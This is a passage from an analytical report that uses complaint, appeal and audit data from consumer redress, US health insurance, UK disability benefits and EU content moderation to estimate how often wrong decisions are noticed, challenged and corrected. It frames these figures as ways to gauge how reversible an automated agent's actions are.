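In the redress trial, customers owed £50 or more responded to the original letter at almost the same rate as those owed less than £10. Adams and Hunt suggest that the letter failed to draw attention to the amount. With the improved letter, the response rose more clearly with the amount owed. When a notice is badly written, people can overlook a large loss as easily as a small one.

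In the UK consumer survey, the median product cost £100 when the consumer acted and £60 when the consumer did not, but Addario and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between a product's value and the likelihood of acting. Prices differed more clearly between the reasons people gave for doing nothing. The median was £30 when they thought the problem was not serious enough and £189 when they expected a complaint to fail, so the expectation of failure kept people from complaining about fairly expensive purchases. Price is only a rough guide to the loss, though, because an expensive product can have a minor fault.

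Rail passengers claimed for 34% of delays of 15 to 29 minutes and 51% of longer ones, for which compensation is usually higher. In the same survey, 55% of claimants and 41% of non-claimants thought compensation under £10 was worth the effort of claiming. For £50 or more, the figures were 94% and 92%. Complaining is evidently more trouble for some people than for others, so c rises gradually with the sum at stake instead of jumping from zero to one at a single threshold.

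*Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) reports much larger differences. Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), identified victims from customer records in nine consumer protection cases. He compared these victims with the complaints about the same companies in Consumer Sentinel, a database of complaints made to government agencies and to private organisations such as the Better Business Bureaus. Because the victims' names came from the companies' own records, his totals include people who never noticed the problem.

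| Case | Business involved | Average loss | Victims | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Payday loan applications | $30–$40 | 2,010,169 | 0.70 |
| Case B | Not disclosed | $40–$90 | 12,311,307 | 0.35 |
| WinFixer | Computer security | $60 | 304,493 | 3.5 |
| SimplePure | Dietary supplements | $90 | 681,124 | 0.95 |
| Platinum | Payday loan applications | $110 | 69,576 | 7.3 |
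| PHLG | Money transfers for impostor scams | $500 | 2,641 | 109 |
| Guidance | Business coaching | $1,600–$8,000 | 6,696 | 29 |
| AdvStrategy | Business opportunities | $2,200 | 11,361 | 28 |
| MoneyNow | Business opportunities | $2,800 | 1,801 | 144 |

The Ideal case is the closest to the telephone company's wrong charge. Ideal bought the details of people who had applied for payday loans and charged them without providing any service. About one in 1,400 of its victims appears in the complaint database. Even in the three cases with average losses above $1,500, only 3% to 14% of victims appear there.

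These rates exclude victims who complained only to the company or their bank, and the fraud survey suggests that complaints to companies and banks are far more common than complaints to public bodies. But Raval included only cases with at least 150 complaints, so he could not study frauds that almost nobody reported. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the amount lost, because business coaching schemes differ from unexplained bank charges in many other ways.

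The complaint rate in the Ideal case may also be low partly because some people never noticed the charge. In the fraud survey, just under 3% of victims complained to a government body, about 40 times the rate for Ideal. The survey counted only people who could describe what had happened to them, whereas Ideal's records covered everyone it had charged. Raval points out that some of those people may not have checked their bank statements. The kinds of fraud and the sums lost also differ, which could explain some of the gap.

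### Who complains

Raval mainly asked whether some communities complain less than others after the same wrong. He had victims' addresses but not their personal characteristics, so he compared areas by zip code. After adjusting for income, education, age and other factors, he estimated that complaints per victim fall by 61% as the share of Black residents rises from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. These estimates describe neighbourhoods and may not apply to every resident.

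A lack of information doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. People in some areas might be less likely to spot a small charge or to know where to report it, but Raval reasoned that somebody who has lost thousands of dollars will almost certainly notice and has a strong reason to find out where to complain. If information were the main cause, the gap should nearly disappear in cases with large losses. For heavily Black areas, it grew from 52% in the cases with small losses to 80% in those with large losses. For heavily Hispanic areas, it narrowed from 76% to 47%, which is still substantial.

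Distrust of government does not explain the pattern well either. Complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private, show a similar pattern. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, Black and Hispanic respondents were at least as likely as white respondents to trust government officials. They were much less likely to say that people in general can be trusted (16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents, compared with 39% of white respondents). Raval thinks a wider sense of exclusion from society may discourage complaints, but describes the evidence for this as limited.

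These differences can mislead anyone who uses complaints to locate harm. Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, found more complaints per head in more heavily Black communities, but did not compare them with lists of victims. His victim study suggests that such figures greatly understate the problem. In the 2015 data, heavily Black communities had a complaint rate only slightly above that of communities with few Black residents. Once he weighted complaints more heavily from areas where victims rarely complain, their estimated rate of victimisation was more than three times as high.

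A company that monitors an agent through complaints faces the same difficulty. Suppose the billing agent wrongly charges 1,000 customers in each of two cities, and 100 complain in the first city but 39 in the second. The company would probably start its investigation in the first city, even though the agent made the same number of errors in both. If engineers then tuned the agent to reduce complaints, they could make it more accurate for the customers already most likely to get their money back.

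Addario and colleagues report that consumers aged 18 to 39 and people in financial difficulty were more likely to have problems and less likely to act on them. In the 2023 rail survey, 41% of disabled passengers claimed, compared with 48% of passengers without a disability or long-term illness. The claim rate was 71% among season ticket holders and 43% among people with return tickets. Season ticket holders travel often, so they may have learned how the process works and be able to reuse their account details.

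The effect of income is less clear. Raval found that complaints per victim were about 31% higher in areas with twice the median income. In the redress trial, customers in areas with larger mortgages were slightly less likely to respond, and Adams and Hunt suggest that wealthier people value their time more. Both findings could be true, because writing to a public agency may depend on confidence and experience, whereas anyone with a few minutes to spare can phone a helpline to claim £21.

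### Whether silence means that nothing was wrong

A company could object that low complaint rates are weak evidence of uncorrected harm, because most customers who don't complain have no reason to. The company's decision may have been correct, or the loss may have been too small for the customer to care about.

The UK consumer survey gives this objection some support. Among incidents in which consumers did nothing, 27% were not serious enough to pursue and 11% resolved themselves. Sellers took some action in 42% of these incidents, so consumers who did nothing did not always bear the full loss. But in 43% of the incidents in which consumers did nothing, the problem mattered to them and they stayed silent because they expected to fail, thought the process would be too long or complicated, did not know how to complain, or felt uncomfortable with the options.

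The survey relies on consumers' own accounts, so it cannot show that the seller was in the wrong. KFF's survey has the same limitation. It found that 17% of people with an insurance problem could not get recommended care as a result, but nobody checked whether the insurers' decisions were correct.

The rail survey comes closer to showing that passengers were owed money, because entitlement depends largely on the length of the delay. The main uncertainty is whether passengers remembered the delay accurately. Small payouts explain only some of the failures to claim. Of the 8% who knew they could claim and chose not to, 41% said the amount was not worth the bother, which is about 3% of all eligible passengers. The 47% who did not realise they could claim are harder to judge, because some of them would have ignored a £4 payment even if they had known about it.

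Raval's cases with large losses provide strong evidence against both explanations. The victims of the business opportunity and coaching schemes never received what the companies had promised, and most people would care about losing $2,000. Yet at least 85% of these victims do not appear in the complaint database. Some may have recovered their money through a bank or from the company, so the lack of complaints does not directly show how much money victims ultimately lost. In the cases with small losses, many victims may have decided that $40 was not worth filling out a form, and some buyers of the dietary supplements may have been satisfied with them.

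The redress trial is the best test because it assigned letters to customers at random. Customers who received the original letter were therefore, on average, as likely to have been misled as those who received the improved one, and the firm owed them similar sums. Five helpful changes to the mailing raised the response from 1.5% to 11.9%. About ten in every 100 customers were thus willing to say that they had been misled and to claim a refund, but would have stayed silent after the original letter, so silence did not show that a customer had no grievance.

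Because the firm paid everyone who said they felt misled, the improved letter could also have attracted responses from some people who had been treated properly. About one in five of the customers who responded did not ask for a refund, which is a little evidence against widespread opportunism. The FCA addressed the problem in a later trial, in which the firm reviewed each case and not everyone was due money. According to *Addressing redress letters* (2018), the aim was to increase responses from eligible customers without encouraging ineligible ones.

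The trial also does not explain why about 88% of customers did not claim even under the best combination of changes. They may have been satisfied with the sale, already received a refund or thrown the letter away unopened. To find out how many of them the firm had misled, one would have to examine a sample of the original sales.

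## How often appeals succeed and what they restore

Institutions count the complaints and appeals they review, so the chance of winning (w in the recourse model) is easier to look up than the chance of noticing a wrong. American health insurers, the UK benefits system and social media platforms in the EU all publish figures for several steps, so readers can follow a batch of decisions from the original ruling to its reversal. There is much less information about r, the share of the loss that a winner gets back.

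### Denied health insurance claims

KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers private plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance website. In 2024, insurers received about 451 million claims for care from providers in their own networks and denied about 85 million of them, or 19%. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials to the insurer, or about three in 1,000. Insurers upheld 165,863 of the denials that patients appealed. If they reversed all the others, they reversed 97,119, or about one in 875 of all denials.

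KFF says insurers upheld 66% of appeals, but the 165,863 upheld appeals are only 63% of the 262,982 total. Withheld data can't explain the gap. The government withholds any count below 10, and KFF treated the missing counts as zero, but with 157 insurers reporting, those counts could add at most about 1,400 upheld appeals. Reaching even 65.5% would take about 6,400. KFF may have calculated the percentage from a smaller group, such as insurers that reported both appeals and outcomes, but it doesn't give a reason. The difference matters little here, because at 66% insurers reversed one denial in about 950, so "roughly one in 900" is a fair summary with either percentage.

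A patient who loses the internal appeal can sometimes ask for an independent external review. Patients did this at least 5,881 times, or about once for every 14,500 denials. Too many outcomes were withheld for KFF to calculate how often patients won. KFF mentions a study of four states, not limited to HealthCare.gov plans, in which almost half of external reviews overturned the denial.

Insurers reversed one in 900 of all denials, but many denials were correct. For example, a patient loses nothing when an insurer rejects a duplicate of a bill it has already paid. Insurers may give several reasons for one denial. Of the reasons they reported, 25% were administrative, including duplicate claims and missing information, 13% were that the plan excluded the service, and only 5% were that the care was not medically necessary.

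Some patients also got their money without appealing. A doctor's office can, for example, correct a misspelled name and bill again, which takes less work than an appeal. KFF doesn't count a claim as denied if the insurer paid it after the provider resubmitted it. But if the provider filed a new claim instead, KFF still counts the original as denied, even if the insurer paid the new one.

These caveats could matter a good deal, but they probably don't make internal appeals an effective remedy for wrong denials in general. If only one denial in ten was wrong, and every reversal corrected a wrong denial, internal appeals corrected little more than 1% of the wrong denials.

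### Refusals before treatment

Insurers also require advance approval, called prior authorisation, for some treatments. People challenge refusals of this approval far more often. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Patients or their providers appealed 11.5% of refusals in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, or about 9% of all refusals.

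Several things could contribute to the large difference from HealthCare.gov claims. A refusal in advance can stop the treatment altogether, so the patient and doctor both have a reason to act immediately. A denied bill may be a duplicate, or may contain a clerical error that the provider can fix by billing again.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans that provide public insurance, mainly for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold on HealthCare.gov. The Medicare Advantage figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large companies, weighted by the number of people each one insures, so the fall from the earlier 80.7% need not mean that appeals became harder to win.

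Success rates also vary widely between insurers. In Medicare Advantage, Centene reversed more than 90% of the refusals that people appealed, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so outsiders can't tell how many patients these percentages represent. An insurer that reports a success rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

KFF notes that a high reversal rate could mean that insurers should have approved the requests at first, or that the requests lacked documents doctors supplied later. In the second case, the insurers may have decided reasonably based on the information they had. Either way, patients needed an appeal to get the treatment, so the refusals are relevant to practical reversibility.

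### Disability benefit decisions

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of a long-term disability. Claimants who disagree with a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to look at it again, a step called mandatory reconsideration. They can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. Claimants asked for a reconsideration of 20% of them, and DWP changed the award in 16% of the reconsiderations it completed. Claimants appealed 7% of the initial decisions. In 19% of those appeals, DWP changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing. The tribunal overturned 65% of the decisions it heard and ruled on, or 3% of all initial decisions.

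Multiplying these rates suggests that reconsideration changed about 3% of initial decisions, DWP conceded before a hearing in a little over 1%, and the tribunal overturned 3%. Together, that is perhaps 7% of decisions. The total may count some people twice, since a claimant can get a small increase at reconsideration and then appeal for more. It may also rise, because some recent cases are unresolved.

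The success rate at reconsideration rose from 23% in January 2019 to 39% that December, after DWP began contacting claimants to collect more evidence. Over the five years to April 2026, it was 28% for reconsiderations of all kinds, including those that followed later reviews of an award. A more thorough review finds more to correct, so w depends on how the institution reviews cases as well as on how many mistakes it made. The rise in 2019 therefore doesn't show that first decisions got worse.

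### Content moderation in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account, or leave up a post they reported. They can complain to the platform and take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged internally.

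This is hard to express as a share of all moderation decisions because the platforms' own counts conflict. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the public database where they must record each decision. For actions that LinkedIn took on its own initiative under its terms, the database held about 150,000 records, while LinkedIn's report listed 4 million. Facebook's two figures were much closer, at 184 million and 172 million.

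According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts and comments in the EU in the first half of 2025. Users complained about 2.25 million removals, and Facebook restored 786,000 items after a complaint, which is 35% of complaints and 3.3% of removals. These percentages are approximate because some complaints concerned content removed before January.

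Very few disputes reach an out-of-court body. The Commission counted just over 1,800 that these bodies reviewed in the same half-year, for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok combined. Even if all of them had concerned Facebook removals, that would be fewer than one for every 10,000 removals.

### The systems compared

The next table expresses all these figures per 1,000 original decisions.

| Original decision | Number | Challenged | Changed after first challenge | Went to next stage | Changed at next stage |
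|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov claim denied, 2024 | 85 million | 3 | 1 | 0.07 | Unknown |
| Medicare Advantage treatment refused, 2024 | 4.1 million | 115 | 93 | About 22 | Unknown |
| PIP initial decision, 2021–2025 | 3.6 million | 197 | About 32 | About 70 | About 43 |
| Facebook content removed, first half of 2025 | 23.8 million | 95 | 33 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |

The PIP row is based on all decisions, including the 54% that awarded the benefit, because claimants can dispute the amount as well as a refusal. Counting only refusals would produce higher rates but leave out people who wanted to dispute the amount they were awarded. The 43 decisions in the last column include about 13 that DWP changed before the hearing. In Medicare Advantage, refusals that the insurer upholds go to an independent reviewer automatically, so the 22 did not depend on patients deciding to continue.

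HealthCare.gov insurers and Facebook each reversed a little over a third of the decisions that people challenged. But Facebook reversed about 30 times as many per 1,000 original decisions, because its users challenged decisions about 30 times as often. The success rate of appeals alone therefore doesn't show how often a system's decisions are reversed.

Neither system's record shows how many wrong decisions it corrected, since nobody knows how many of the original decisions were wrong. Facebook's higher figure could reflect easier complaints, more mistakes or both.

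### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The 65% overturn rate at the PIP tribunal covers only decisions that claimants chose to challenge twice, so it doesn't show that DWP gets 65% of its decisions wrong. The challenged decisions are not a random sample, and people with good reason to think they were wronged are probably more likely to persist.

The size of this effect depends on how differently people behave after right and wrong decisions. Suppose reviewers never make mistakes. Then

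overturn rate = e·a ÷ (e·a + (1 − e)·b)

where e is the share of decisions that are wrong, a is the chance that someone appeals a wrong decision, and b is the chance that someone appeals a correct one. In the recourse model, a is n·c.

An overturn rate can be much higher or lower than the error rate, depending on which decisions people appeal. If 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and people appeal 20% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, reviewers receive 20 sound appeals and 45 unsound ones. The overturn rate is then 31%, about three times the error rate of 10%. If people appeal both kinds equally often, the overturn rate is also 10%. If they still appeal 5% of the correct decisions but only 2% of the wrong ones, perhaps because the people affected are ill or don't know they were wronged, the overturn rate is about 4%.

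Facebook's figures show how misleading the success rate of complaints can be. The percentages below are calculated from Meta's counts.

| Reason for removal | Removals that led to a complaint | Complaints that led to restoration | Removals restored after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
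| Spam | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |

Complaints about cybersecurity removals succeeded eight times as often as complaints about hateful conduct removals, yet Facebook restored the same share of removals in both categories. These figures fit three possible explanations. People may have complained about security removals only when the mistake was obvious, while people accused of hateful conduct often disputed the rule itself. Reviewers may have applied different standards to the two categories, or many people may have overlooked wrong security removals.

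PIP has a similar contrast between initial decisions and later reviews of existing awards. The tribunal overturned 80% of the review decisions it heard, compared with 65% of initial decisions. But it overturned only 1% of all review decisions, compared with 3% of all initial ones. Claimants appealed a smaller share of review decisions, and DWP conceded 45% of those appeals before the hearing.

Selection can even change which group appears to have the stronger complaints. At Facebook, 35% of complaints about the removal of ordinary content succeeded, but only 10% of reporters' complaints about ordinary content being left up did. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes about six platforms, overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave content up in cases where it could examine the content (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Reporters did worse than posters in Facebook's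 own review but better at the independent body. Different people bring the two kinds of dispute, and organisations that monitor hate speech may choose their strongest examples.

Appeals can also succeed because the institution doesn't take part. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, adds up the reports of the largest platforms and finds that out-of-court bodies decided 85.5% of disputes against them in the second half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, decided 88% of its cases for the user between April 2025 and March 2026, but 72% of its decisions were defaults, which it makes when a platform doesn't supply the disputed content. In the cases it could review, users won 59% of the time. If other bodies handle missing content the same way, much of Maynard's 85.5% may come from platforms failing to supply content rather than from reviewers finding mistakes.

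Court cases go through even more selection. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal cases about decisions that involved algorithms. Among the 120 that had ended, people who obtained some evidence about how the system had treated them succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Stewart warns that the association almost certainly reflects selection. Lawyers prefer strong cases and are good at obtaining documents, so evidence and success would go together even if the evidence made no difference. Many people with weak cases, or no lawyer, never reach a court.

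Meta reports that Facebook and Instagram later reversed 4.1% of their automated actions. It calls this rate an approximate indicator of accuracy, because "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". For ordinary Facebook content, the rate ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The software may be less accurate in Maltese, or Maltese speakers may complain more. An engineer would need to check a random sample of removals in each language to find out.

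### When appeals separate wrong decisions from right ones

Selection in who appeals can also be an advantage. Steven Shavell, a legal economist, argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that people often know whether a decision about them was wrong. If appealing costs something and reviewers are reasonably accurate, only those who were wronged will find an appeal worthwhile. The institution can then correct its mistakes by reviewing only the small number of decisions that are appealed.

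In the notation of the recourse model, let u be the chance that someone wins an appeal against a correct decision. The appeals separate the two groups when

u·r·H < k < w·r·H

The cost of appealing, k, has to fall between what a correctly treated person can expect to gain from an appeal (the left side) and what a wronged person can expect to gain (the right side).

In the example of the $200 phone charge, a wronged customer has a 50% chance of winning and gets back 90% of the money if she wins, so her expected gain is $90. If a customer who owed the $200 has a 10% chance of winning, his expected gain is $18. Because complaining costs $30, only the wronged customer complains, which is the result Shavell hopes for.

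The same procedure works badly for some other amounts. A $50 charge is too small for either customer to complain about. For a $2,000 charge, the expected gain is $900 for the wronged customer and $180 for the one who owed the money, so both complain. With these values, only the wronged customer complains when the charge is between about $67 and $333. Shavell considers fees and subsidies as ways to adjust the cost of complaining. A $200 fee would discourage the customer who owed the $2,000 but not the wronged customer. It would also exclude any wronged customer who didn't have $200 to spare.

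An institution can safely treat a low number of appeals as a sign of accuracy only if several conditions hold, and the evidence from these three systems suggests that they often don't. If separation worked perfectly, nobody would appeal a correct decision, and the lack of an appeal would be good evidence that the decision was right.

People have to know that they were wronged. A PIP claimant knows more about her own daily difficulties than the assessor does, so she may be able to judge the decision well if she understands the rules. A patient who receives a denied bill may have no idea whether the plan really excludes the service. The stranger whom an agent removed from a gym waitlist apparently didn't know it had happened. The rail and health insurance surveys found that many people also don't know that a remedy exists. Those people stay silent even when the expected gain is large.

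The reviewer has to be able to tell correct decisions from wrong ones. If u and w are equal, the two groups have the same reason to appeal, and making appeals harder or more expensive can't separate them. This can happen when a reviewer relies on the same record as the original decision maker. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review* notes that PIP reconsiderations rely on the original assessment. That may be one reason claimants win much more often at the tribunal, though those who go on to it may also have stronger cases.

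People also need a way to present their side. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary view that Meta makes it difficult for users to support their appeals with explanations and evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission is right, a user whose joke Facebook mistook for a threat might be unable to supply the context that shows it was a joke.

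The cost of appealing also has to be similar for everyone, or at least unrelated to who was wronged. Otherwise, who complains depends partly on who has free time. A wronged customer who expects to gain $90 by complaining stays silent if he would lose $100 in wages to do it. A customer who owed the money expects to gain only $18, but she complains if it costs her $5.

The risk of ending up worse off can also deter people whose complaints are sound. According to the Scottish Commission's review, a PIP reconsideration can lower an existing award. A claimant who receives the standard rate and believes she should get the higher one has to consider whether she could lose what she has by asking for more. Someone whose claim DWP refused completely has no award to lose, so she may challenge the decision when a claimant with an equally strong case and an existing award would not.

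When complaining is very easy, by contrast, many people complain with little hope of success, and reviewers have to sort through all the complaints. Maynard finds that YouTube reversed its decision in only 9.6% of the complaints it decided in the second half of 2025, and that it suspended users about 1.5 million times for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. These figures could mean that complaining is too easy to discourage weak claims. They could also mean that YouTube is too reluctant to admit mistakes, since it judged both the complaints and whether they were unfounded.

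Shavell's argument gives a designer reason to expect more errors among appealed decisions than among others, but not to assume that decisions nobody appealed were correct. In the trial of redress letters, for example, whether customers stayed silent depended heavily on how clearly the firm had written to them.

### What a successful appeal restores

Institutions usually record an appeal as successful when the decision is changed. For the person who appealed, the result depends on how long the appeal took, what she lost in the meantime and whether anyone carried out the new decision.

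Waiting times vary widely. Meta reports a median of 0.9 hours for deciding complaints from users whose content or accounts it restricted on Facebook and Instagram, while Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends a shop's account and the owner loses €50 of profit a day. If the platform restores the account 0.9 hours after she complains, she loses about €2 while she waits. If she wins at an independent body after 65 days, she has lost €3,250 by then, and she keeps losing money until the platform acts on the decision. Both cases count as restored accounts, but restoring the account doesn't repay the profit she lost.

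Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee that the action will be undone. Appeals Centre Europe's decisions are not binding, and platforms don't consistently report whether they have followed them. A photographer in Czechia challenged the removal of an artistic nude photo in December 2025, and Meta restored it in March 2026 after the Appeals Centre found in the photographer's favour. In other cases, neither the user nor the Appeals Centre may learn the outcome. Stewart lists winning a challenge without getting the correction as a separate kind of failure, and gives the example of a credit bureau that admits an error but leaves the record unchanged.

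Suspended accounts have been the worst case. The Appeals Centre received more than 5,000 requests within its remit to review a suspension, but by the end of March 2026 it had received the relevant content and made a decision in fewer than 150. It otherwise issued default decisions in the users' favour, and many of those users wrote back in frustration. Using the 88% overall success rate as w and assuming that every winner got the account back would greatly overestimate how much users recovered.

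Some disputes concern harm that a later decision can't undo. About 39% of the eligible disputes asked a platform to take content down, and the largest group concerned hate speech. Removing a post after two months prevents more people from seeing it, but the people it targeted, their neighbours and their colleagues have already read it. Most of its audience may have come in the first few days.

Benefits are easier to restore, because payments can be backdated. According to DWP, entitlement to PIP on a new claim starts on the date of the claim or at the end of a three-month qualifying period, even if the decision comes later. A claimant who wins an appeal should therefore receive arrears. For people moving to PIP from the older disability benefit, entitlement starts around four weeks after the PIP decision.

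The wait can still be long. In April 2026, half of new claimants waited more than 18 weeks for a first decision. The median reconsideration took another 43 days, down from the 87 days that Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* gives for October 2025. A typical claimant would have waited about 24 weeks, plus any time she took to prepare her reconsideration request, before she could appeal to the tribunal.

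Arrears repay the money a claimant was owed, but they can arrive too late to serve its purpose. Suppose a claimant is entitled to £100 a week, which she would have spent on taxis because she can't use the bus. If she wins her appeal after a year, she receives £5,200, so r is 1 if only the payment counts. But she has still missed appointments and family visits, and if she borrowed money to keep going, the arrears may not cover the interest. An analyst who counts only the payment will overestimate how reversible the decision was in practice for the people who most needed the money at the time.

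A similar distinction applies to health insurance. An insurer that reverses its denial of a bill for past treatment can restore nearly everything by paying the bill. If it instead refused to approve treatment in advance, a reversal restores permission to have the treatment, but the patient has already spent weeks in pain or with a condition that may have worsened. Insurers must publish how quickly they answer initial requests for approval, and KFF found a median of about one day. They don't have to publish how long appeals take, so r is hardest to estimate for these refusals, where delay may do the most damage.

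The Medicare Advantage figure of 80.7% also includes partial reversals. If a doctor requests 20 physiotherapy sessions and the insurer refuses them all but approves ten on appeal, the refusal counts as overturned, although the patient gets only half the sessions.

Finally, winning an appeal doesn't give people back the time and effort they spent on it. The figures in the table of the four kinds of decision leave out the hours that patients, claimants and users spent on forms, phone calls and evidence, so they can't be used to estimate k. *The cost of not getting Personal Independence Payment decisions right* (2024) does estimate the institution's spending, putting DWP's administrative cost for the decisions overturned on appeal in 2019/20 at £23–29 million. Claimants won 59,400 appeals that year, so each successful appeal cost the department roughly £390 to £490 on average.

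## Estimating correction rates from incomplete data

To judge how reversible an agent's action is, a designer needs to know what share of the wrong actions somebody corrects. This share is the correction rate. If the institution never finds its own mistakes, the correction rate is n·c·w in the recourse model, the chance that an affected party notices, complains and wins. Published records usually give something else, the share of all decisions that people appealed and institutions overturned. The two are connected by a simple division:

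correction rate = share of all decisions that were wrong and then corrected ÷ share of all decisions that were wrong

Appeal statistics provide an approximate numerator for the correction rate. The denominator is unknown because nobody has checked the decisions that people didn't appeal.

### Bounds from appeals alone

Patients appealed 0.31% of the claims that HealthCare.gov insurers denied in 2024, and according to KFF, the insurers reversed 34% of the denials appealed, or about 0.1% of all denials. If every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.8%. It would be 0.1% if all the unappealed denials were right, and 99.8% if they were all wrong, since only the 0.2% upheld on appeal would then be right.

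If we assume nothing about the unreviewed cases, the correction rate through appeals could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 100%. These are worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data.

The estimate can stay wide even when more people appeal. In Medicare Advantage, 11.5% of treatment refusals were appealed and 80.7% of those were reversed, so the same reasoning puts the share of wrong refusals between 9% and 98%.

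The extreme values are implausible, but appeal data can't show which values between them are realistic. For the HealthCare.gov denials, the estimated correction rate depends almost entirely on the error rate.

| If this share of denials was wrong | Appeals corrected this share of the wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.5% |

Even a small random check would narrow the range considerably. If reviewers examined 400 randomly chosen denials and found 20 wrong, the error rate would probably be between 3% and 8%. Appeals would then have corrected about 1% to 3.5% of the wrong denials.

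### What random audits found

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) is an audit of this kind by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. The auditors randomly chose 250 refusals to approve treatment in advance and 250 refusals to pay for care already received, from those that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. After they removed cases that didn't qualify, such as duplicate bills, 247 treatment refusals and 183 payment refusals remained.

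Coding experts checked each file against Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians examined the 162 cases that raised a question of medical necessity. If a physician thought the care was necessary, a panel of three had to agree before the case counted as a wrong refusal. The auditors requested the files three months after the refusals, so they could also see which mistakes the insurers had already corrected.

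The US Department of Labor oversees a similar audit of unemployment benefits. According to its *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state samples 150 cases a year for each of three kinds of refusal: those based on past earnings, the reason for leaving a job, and continuing conditions such as looking for work. Investigators verify the file and gather new facts. They then calculate the error rate twice, the second time leaving out mistakes that the agency had already corrected or the claimant had already reversed on appeal. The difference between the two rates is the share of refusals that were wrong and then corrected.

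The next table combines the health audit with results for July 2019 to March 2020 from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Data Summary*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Refusal | Wrong | Wrong and corrected | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, treatment | 13.3% | 2.8% | 21% |
| Medicare Advantage, payment | 18.1% | 6.3% | 35% |
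| Unemployment, past earnings | 17.7% | 3.5% | 20% |
| Unemployment, reason for leaving job | 10.3% | 3.2% | 31% |
| Unemployment, continuing conditions | 13.1% | 3.8% | 29% |

In all five groups, between a fifth and about a third of the wrong refusals had been corrected by the time of the audit, and others may have been corrected later. *Denied Claims Accuracy Pilot Project* (Woodbury and Vroman, 2000) reports a similar result from an earlier trial in five states, where agencies, employers and appeals together corrected more than a quarter of the wrong refusals in the first two unemployment categories.

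The health figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for wrong treatment refusals runs from 8.9% to 19.3%, and the sample probably contained only a few dozen such refusals. Whether they were all wrong is also open to dispute, because government guidance didn't make clear when insurers could apply their own clinical criteria. Some may have been permissible, although the patients would probably have got the treatment under the traditional public programme.

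In the health audit's sample, insurers reversed every wrong treatment refusal that somebody had appealed, so w in the recourse model was close to 1 for wrong refusals. Nearly all the uncorrected ones stood because no patient or doctor appealed.

### Why appeal counts are a poor substitute

An analyst without the audit's count of corrections might estimate the correction rate by dividing the official share of refusals overturned on appeal by the error rate. For Medicare Advantage, this would have given too high a figure. In 2018, insurers overturned 86,193 of 1.5 million treatment refusals on appeal, or 5.7%. Dividing by the audit's error rate of 13.3% gives a correction rate of 43%, twice the 21% that the auditors found. One likely reason for the gap is that insurers also reverse refusals that were reasonable given the documents they had at first.

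For payment refusals, the official count was 258,524 out of 56.2 million, or about 0.5%. Dividing that by 18.1% gives a correction rate of under 3%, compared with 35% in the audit. Doctors and hospitals contracted with an insurer use a separate dispute process, which probably explains much of the gap. The official counts also cover a different year and more insurers. The 2% in the HealthCare.gov example covers only appeals, so it could also be far too low as an estimate of all corrections.

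### What audits can miss

An audit that relies on the original file can repeat the original mistake. Woodbury and Vroman compared full investigations with a cheaper review of what the agency had on record. The cheaper review could identify at most 41% of the wrong refusals that didn't concern past earnings, however they adjusted the scoring. It was especially likely to miss errors that only an interview with the claimant or a third party revealed.

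Even full investigations don't always include an interview with the claimant. In the Labor Department's 2024 audits, investigators did not interview the claimant in 56% of the past-earnings cases, 50% of the job-separation cases and 41% of the rest. They could still consult employers and records, but they may have missed errors that only the claimant could have explained.

Mistakes can't always be corrected after they are found. In 2019–20, state rules prevented official action on about a fifth of the wrong job-separation refusals that the auditors identified. Some of these rules make a decision final after a certain time.

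### Michigan's automated fraud findings

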